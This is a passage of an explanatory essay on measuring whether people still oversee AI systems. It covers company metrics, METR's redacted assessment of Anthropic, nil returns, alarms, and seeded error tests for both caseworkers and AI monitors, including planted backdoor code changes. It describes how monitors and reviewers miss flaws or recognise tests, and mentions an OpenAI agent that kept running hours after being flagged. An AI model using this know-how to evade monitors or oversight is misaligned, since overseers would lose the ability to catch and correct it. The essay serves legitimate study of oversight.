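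Measuring the gap in a company's oversight requires an estimate of how much oversight it needs, just as counting missing events requires a baseline, and that estimate is equally open to dispute. Chan and colleagues look at changes rather than set an absolute level, because people disagree about how much money and delay safety is worth. So nobody can yet state the size of the gap at any company, but it may still be possible to show that it is widening. If the amount of AI-written code doubles, its error rate and the stakes stay the same, and people spend no more time on review, then the gap has grown, whatever its initial size.

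Of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, four come closest to measuring human acts that stop happening. One is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify what is on their screens and report the share of time spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output. If the average researcher went from eight hours of review a week to three while agents produced more, that would be direct evidence that people were checking less. But the software can't measure how hard someone is thinking or record the thinking they do away from the screen, and staff may object to the surveillance.

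A company could also publish how many AI researchers it employs, by team and seniority. As with the caseworkers, a smaller staff would be a weaker check. But Chan and colleagues warn that headcount may stay high or rise until automation is nearly complete, because people who do the steps AI can't do become more valuable. A steady headcount is therefore weak reassurance, and a fall might come too late to serve as a warning.

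Permission lists would record what AI systems may do with different levels of human approval, including none. If a company began letting agents start experiments below a certain cost without asking, the list would have the unusual advantage of showing the day from which human approval was no longer required. It wouldn't show how often agents used the permission, or whether people took the remaining approvals seriously. Anthropic said in a November filing that it was considering requiring human review and approval of certain decisions, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, it has not yet specified which ones.

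The last of the four is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run or how to divide computing power among teams. The people responsible would report whether AI had proposed the options, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. Of the four, the survey comes closest to the decisions that matter most for human control, and there are few enough of them to track individually. However, researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to consider the answers highly sensitive, so they suggest confidential reporting to governments.

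### What an outside evaluator could check

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has examined Anthropic much more closely than the public can. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

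The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main calculation gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

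News reports dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

A doubling of speed is evidence about productivity, but it doesn't show how much of the work people check. According to the website Globaia, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. This fits Anthropic's own figures, in which most work is at AL3. But speed does affect how much oversight a company needs. If models improve twice as fast and people spend the same number of hours on review each month, each improvement gets half as much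 review time.

Readers of METR's report can't check much of its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway through the assessment.

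METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. Readers can't learn this from New York's layoff forms, where an empty box is ambiguous.

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public August report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. A careful outsider with only the public report would have been more confident than Anthropic that the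 figure was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company and expects them to monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. The evaluators could compare Claude's ratings with their own on a sample of tasks, or ask how long a reviewer spends on each of the 50 transcripts.

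AI companies may find it harder to learn from staff how much people still decide. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used a model. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size and the framing and coarseness of the questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. A survey about high-stakes decisions would face the same difficulties, especially if it asked staff to look back over a whole year. A company would get more reliable answers by adding a few specific questions to each approval form, such as whether the person signing had considered any option the AI had not proposed.

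## How could institutions make sure that such absences are noticed?

Most records change only when somebody acts, so to notice missing acts, an institution needs a system that alerts it when an expected act doesn't happen. Libraries do this with due dates. The system sends a reminder if a book isn't returned on time, so the librarian doesn't have to remember who borrowed it. The benefits office could do the same for its human decisions and reviews if it first decided which ones to expect.

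### Lists and nil returns

The easiest method is to list what people are expected to do before the year begins. This also sets the baseline before anyone has a reason to argue about it. The office's list might require a supervisor to reread 30 refusals a month and the manager to fill any vacant caseworker post within six months. Airlines keep such lists for maintenance, and an aircraft may not fly once a required inspection is overdue.

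A manager can get around the list by shortening it. If rereading refusals is left off next year's list, it can't be marked overdue. The office should therefore keep its old lists and have a named person give a reason for every deletion. This method protects routine checks much better than the kind of judgement Petrov used, because nobody can list an act that nobody has thought of.

A nil return is a required report of "none", which lets readers tell a count of zero from a missing report. New York's layoff form doesn't allow this, because its empty box is ambiguous. American rules for clinical laboratories are stricter. Laboratories must report what they find in the test samples they receive, and one that returns no results in time scores 0, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. A laboratory that had suspended patient testing can ask for leniency only if it gave notice before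 the deadline and took part in the previous two rounds.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, required airports to send headquarters monthly results from a test of screeners, but didn't enforce the requirement. In the test, X-ray machines project fake weapons onto images of real bags to check whether screeners spot them. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), Senate testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that nearly 14% of airports sent no results in fiscal year 2013. The TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported. In the years Grover examined, some airports had legitimate reasons for not reporting, such as having no flights for part of the year or new machines with the test feature switched off. If these airports had filed nil returns, stating that they had no results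 to send, headquarters could have told them from the negligent ones. By 2014 all the largest airports were reporting, but 18.6% of the smallest were not, so any national average would have represented the large airports best.

Nil returns take minutes to complete, but people can type "none" out of habit. It helps to ask as well for the number of times the event could have happened, as in "no overrides in 2,500 claims, of which caseworkers opened 2,100". That answer is harder to give without checking, and a false figure is easier to challenge than an empty box.

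### Alarms for a signal that stops

Nil returns may arrive months after people stop doing something, but an alarm can react sooner. On many trains, the brakes come on if the driver stops pressing a pedal. The TSA planned a similar system to automatically identify airports missing from its database.

The benefits office normally has 200 overrides a year, and it could set an alarm to go off when too long passes without one. An alarm set to go off after five and a half days, when about three overrides would have been expected, would be triggered by chance alone about ten times a year. Waiting 13 days would cut that to about once in six years.

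Caseworkers could keep either alarm from going off by making one trivial override every five days. A signal can also continue after the person sending it has stopped paying attention. In 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of his legs apparently held the pedal down, and seven people died when the train left the track.

### Planting known errors

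A seeded test measures attention directly by placing known errors among real cases. Suppose the benefits office plants 60 wrong suggestions over a year and caseworkers catch 24. The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%.

Planting errors in the software's decisions can help to explain a low number of overrides. Suppose caseworkers overrode only 20 real decisions in a year and caught 40% of the planted errors. If they caught real errors at the same rate, the software probably made about 50, and the low number is mostly good news. But if experienced staff decide a sample of claims afresh and estimate that the software made 400 errors, caseworkers caught at most 5% of them. Either the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones or the caseworkers recognised the tests.

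Ghanem proposes a ratio that would expose such a difference. It is the share of the machine's own errors that a reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. Here it is 95% divided by 60%, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean she was as good at finding the machine's errors as the planted ones. Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own, but has not tested this.

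Seeded tests need careful preparation. If the office alters the suggestion on a real claim, then before the letter goes out, someone must correct any error the caseworker missed. Otherwise the claimant could lose money because of the test. Invented claimants avoid this risk, but they need payslips and bank records good enough to fool an experienced caseworker.

Sixty tests a year are also too few to detect a trend reliably. If caseworkers caught 15 of 60 the next year, the fall from 40% to 25% could be due to chance. The office would need about 150 tests a year to detect a fall of that size reliably.

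Planting errors also changes the catch rate that the office is trying to measure. People miss fewer errors when errors are common, and if the software makes only 50 a year, 60 planted ones more than double the total. The TSA sees this as a benefit, since according to Grover the false weapons help keep screeners attentive. But the catch rate could drop if the tests ended.

### When reviewers recognise the test

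People who suspect a test have a reason to try harder, and may do things they would never do in ordinary work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that laboratories may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they normally analyse each sample once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories halting other work and recalibrating their instruments when test samples arrive. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, ordinary forensic proficiency tests don't resemble casework in their packaging or paperwork, and analysts know they are being tested.

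American clinical laboratories also know which samples are tests, but not what is in them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* therefore requires them to document that they handled test samples like patients' samples. Under an older ruling from the Department of Health and Human Services, a laboratory that deliberately has another laboratory analyze a test sample loses its certificate for at least a year. CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), guidance from the agency that oversees these laboratories, still tells them never to split a test sample with another laboratory.

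Airport tests give the best evidence of how much it matters whether screeners can recognise a test. Besides projecting false weapons onto X-ray screens, the TSA sends undercover testers through checkpoints with real objects. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had run at 40 airports, and screeners performed worse for the contractor. The TSA then set up its own headquarters teams to check local results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed more than 15,000 tests from 2017 and early 2018 and found that screeners still caught more when local staff ran the test.

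GAO's auditors also watched some of the tests. Screeners passed every locally run test the auditors saw, but failed many of those run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag.

Results can be distorted even if caseworkers recognise only a few test cases. If they recognised 12 of the 60 planted errors and caught all 12, they caught only 12 of the other 48, which is 25% rather than the overall 40%. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly. The office could also ask caseworkers to report any case they suspect is a test, and analyse those cases separately.

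A forensic laboratory in Houston has shown that blind testing can work on a large scale. Its quality staff submit invented cases as if they were ordinary ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples from 2015 to 2018 and completed 901. Analysts recognised 51 of the completed samples, or about 6%. The laboratory aimed for blind samples equal to 5% of its monthly caseload. For the benefits office, that would mean about 500 planted claims a year.

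### Working without the machine

Seeded tests can't measure how many errors the software makes, so the office needs caseworkers to decide real claims without seeing the software's suggestions. If each claim takes an hour, 500 claims would take about a third of one caseworker's year. The office should choose the claims at random, because a manager who wanted a reassuring result could otherwise pick easy ones.

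When a person disagrees with the software, the software isn't necessarily wrong, so two people should independently decide some of the same claims. If they disagree with each other on 6% of claims and with the software on 7%, most of the disagreement with the software is probably the ordinary kind that arises when two people judge the same file.

Institutions can hold practice runs in which the whole office works with the software switched off. Ghanem argues that organisations have to schedule unaided practice, because people who no longer do routine work lose the competence to intervene. Ghanem also wants drills in which staff halt the system and record how long it takes. There is a loose precedent in aviation, where the American regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

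About 40 claims reach the benefits office each working day. If only two caseworkers are left, they can decide about 16 in eight hours, leaving 24 undecided. The manager could work that out on paper, but she would need a practice run to find out that caseworkers now take 90 minutes a claim instead of an hour, or that nobody can find the old payment tables.

Practice runs delay real claims, and staff may make worse decisions than the software. The office can limit the harm by comparing their decisions with the software's suggestions before it sends any letters. A manager could also make the result look better by choosing a quiet day and her best staff, so an outsider should choose the date. Even then, a single day is an easy test, because the backlog would reach about 500 claims after a month without the software.

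### Who would collect the figures, and why they might not

The manager of the benefits office could run these tests herself, but she would be measuring her own performance. If she publishes a catch rate of 40%, a newspaper may report that caseworkers miss most errors. The manager of a neighbouring office that has never run a test has no such figure to explain. To get honest results, an agency would have to require tests at every office and send testers who don't work there.

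A measure also tends to deteriorate once it becomes a target. The TSA reported the results of its locally run tests to the White House budget office as a measure of screener performance, although the testers worked for the airports' own TSA managers. From fiscal year 2018, it also judged those managers on how closely local results matched those of the headquarters teams. The rule is clever because it penalises unreliable figures instead of low ones, but a manager could also satisfy it by warning screeners when the headquarters team was coming.

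Privacy is another obstacle, because outside testers would see claimants' medical and financial details. Caseworkers may also reasonably fear that their employer will use the tests to discipline them. The results would be a poor basis for discipline, because if 12 caseworkers share the 60 planted errors, each gets only five. A caseworker who catches two has a catch rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 77%.

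Secrecy is sometimes justified. The American government classifies the TSA's detection rates because terrorists could use them, and companies make similar arguments about trade secrets. However, GAO saw the figures and could tell the public, without publishing them, that some were unreliable. An auditor with full access to a software supplier's records could report on them in the same way.

Even good tests achieve little if nobody acts on the results. From 2015, the TSA's inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, the process had formally resolved none, and deciding which office should start work had sometimes taken up to seven months.

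### What AI companies could disclose to governments

Pistillo and colleagues propose a minimum standard for what AI companies should disclose about handing research to their own agents. A task force at the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would write the first version. Companies would report confidentially to government, in published safety reports, or both, and independent or government assessors would check the reports. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough, partly because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence.

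Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people and describe every case in which an AI agent made one anyway. They would also report how much computing power agents may use for experiments without asking. These disclosures would be fairly hard to manipulate, because an assessor could compare them with the permissions in the company's systems.

The central proposal is a seeded test, in which the company would plant flaws across all its agents' activity, such as a code change that creates a backdoor, and report the share that neither its automated monitors nor its staff caught. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what monitors flag. Anthropic's test of 1,053 people examined users approving commands, which is a different job. This gap in testing is real, although Apollo Research, which published the proposal, already tests monitors for AI companies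 and might gain work from such a standard.

A single miss rate for monitors and staff combined could hide the failure it is supposed to detect. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws and its monitors identify 980. The miss rate is 1.8% if staff catch two of the remaining 20, and 0.2% if they catch 18. Both figures look excellent, although staff caught 10% of the flaws that reached them in the first case and 90% in the second. Since Pistillo and colleagues care most about human reviewers, companies should publish the human catch rate separately.

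The same approach would work less well for high-stakes decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want to know how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents, but a company that makes 20 such decisions a year can hardly plant more than two flawed proposals. If staff reject both, their true rejection rate could still be as low as about 22%.

Companies would also report how long they take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in flags could make such delays much longer. At 50 reviews a week, a company would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that it could speed up in an emergency. A company could shorten its reported times by letting agents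 resolve flags, so the researchers want those cases reported separately.

### Adding indicators together

A government that collected all this might want a single score for human influence. The score would depend heavily on the weights. In this invented example, each indicator stood at 100 in 2026:

| | Level in 2030 | Equal weights | Politics weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic influence | 60 | 33.3% | 10% |
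| Political influence | 110 | 33.3% | 80% |
| Cultural influence | 100 | 33.3% | 10% |
| **Overall score** | | **90** | **104** |

People have lost a tenth of their influence if all kinds are weighted equally, but have gained a little if politics gets most of the weight. Statistics can't determine which weighting is right, because the choice depends on which kinds of influence people value and which ones protect the others.

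An average also assumes that a gain in one area makes up for a loss in another, which is only sometimes true. Workers who lose bargaining power might vote for a generous state income, but the state would then control their income as well as their laws, and they would have less to bargain with if it ignored their interests. Multiplying the indicators instead would reduce the overall score to zero if any one area fell to zero. That seems too pessimistic for culture but perhaps about right for politics.

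Many indicators also measure the same thing. When an agency installs new software, overrides, junior hiring and review time may all fall together. Ten falling indicators might therefore reflect one event and be weaker evidence than they appear. If their average correlation is 0.8, averaging all ten reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent indicators.

Effects can take years to pass from one system to another. Kulveit and colleagues expect lost economic influence to weaken people's political influence, but a government might keep courting voters for a decade after it stopped needing their taxes. Meanwhile, a score based on current levels of influence would understate the loss already on its way. A forecast could allow for the delay, but nobody has reliable estimates of how large these effects are or how long they take.

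There is also no agreed threshold below which a score should cause alarm. A limit is easier to justify for a single institution. The benefits office could decide, for instance, that it must be able to handle urgent claims for a month without its software, and test this with a long enough practice run. A country could publish many such results side by side without adding them up.

### The "policy myopia" model

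Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026) is one attempt to express the whole process in a few equations. Sahoo imagines governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, less visible risks. Sahoo argues that this leads governments to treat human deliberation as a harmful delay and to hand more decisions to machines. People then lose the capacity to challenge those decisions, which makes further delegation more likely.

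In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

In Sahoo's model, people lose 8% of their capacity to contest and change the machine's recommendations each year if all decisions are made without human deliberation, and another 9% if they leave that capacity unused. If both happen, they lose 17% of what remains each year and have about 6% of their original capacity left after 15 years.

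Sahoo concludes that capacity becomes impossible to restore after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other erosion rates, and treats the fact that this point always arrives as a sign of robustness. But capacity in the equation can only fall or stay the same, so permanent loss is built into the model. Sahoo also reports that a full redesign of institutions would allow capacity to recover, a result this equation can't produce.

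A small change to Sahoo's model makes the outcome depend on what institutions do. Suppose people lose a share l of their capacity each year, while training and practice restore a share r of what is missing. Capacity then settles at r/(l + r) of its original level, which is about 23% if l is 17% and r is 5%. If people delegate only half of all decisions and keep using their capacity, l falls to 4% and capacity settles at about 56%. These figures are no better founded than Sahoo's, but the comparison shows how much depends on the restoration term, which Sahoo's model lacks.

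The erosion rates have little support. For δ, Sahoo combines losses per year with losses per "task cycle" and per change of staff. One experiment reportedly found that people's ability to correct an AI system declined by 10–15% a month. Sahoo uses this to support a rate of 10–15% a year, but the monthly loss would compound to 72–86% a year. For α, the appendix converts monthly losses of 5–20% to 8–12% a year, then a paragraph later converts monthly losses of 10–20% to 60–95% a year.

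Several of the cited works seem unsuited to the purpose. For the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month, Sahoo cites a 2009 article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The source for losses when organisations change leaders is *Feeding the Beast*, a paper about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. The figure for the Pentagon's declining technical ability comes from an article in the magazine *The Nation*. The titles don't prove that the figures are missing from these works, but anyone who wanted to use the rates would need to check each one.

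Sahoo tests the model against American federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes these sums as about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which looks wrong because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Prevention spending fell by less than 3% a year. If spending is a fair stand-in for capacity, that is closer to Sahoo's slowest scenario, in which the point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years. AI played no part in most of this period, so we can't tell from the figures what delegating decisions to it would do.

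Sahoo's proposed indicators are more useful than the model. They include how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention and how often people challenge a machine's recommendations. A fall in challenges is as ambiguous as a fall in overrides, but an agency could combine this indicator with seeded tests.

Sahoo also warns that formal channels for objections can make delegation look more legitimate than it is. The benefits office could likewise cite its nil returns and planted errors as proof of human control even while caseworkers missed most of the errors. Every such safeguard also needs people who understand the work. If nobody at the office can decide a claim unaided, nobody can write a convincing wrong suggestion or tell whether a suggestion is right. The office would therefore have to begin its tests while it still employs people who can decide claims themselves.
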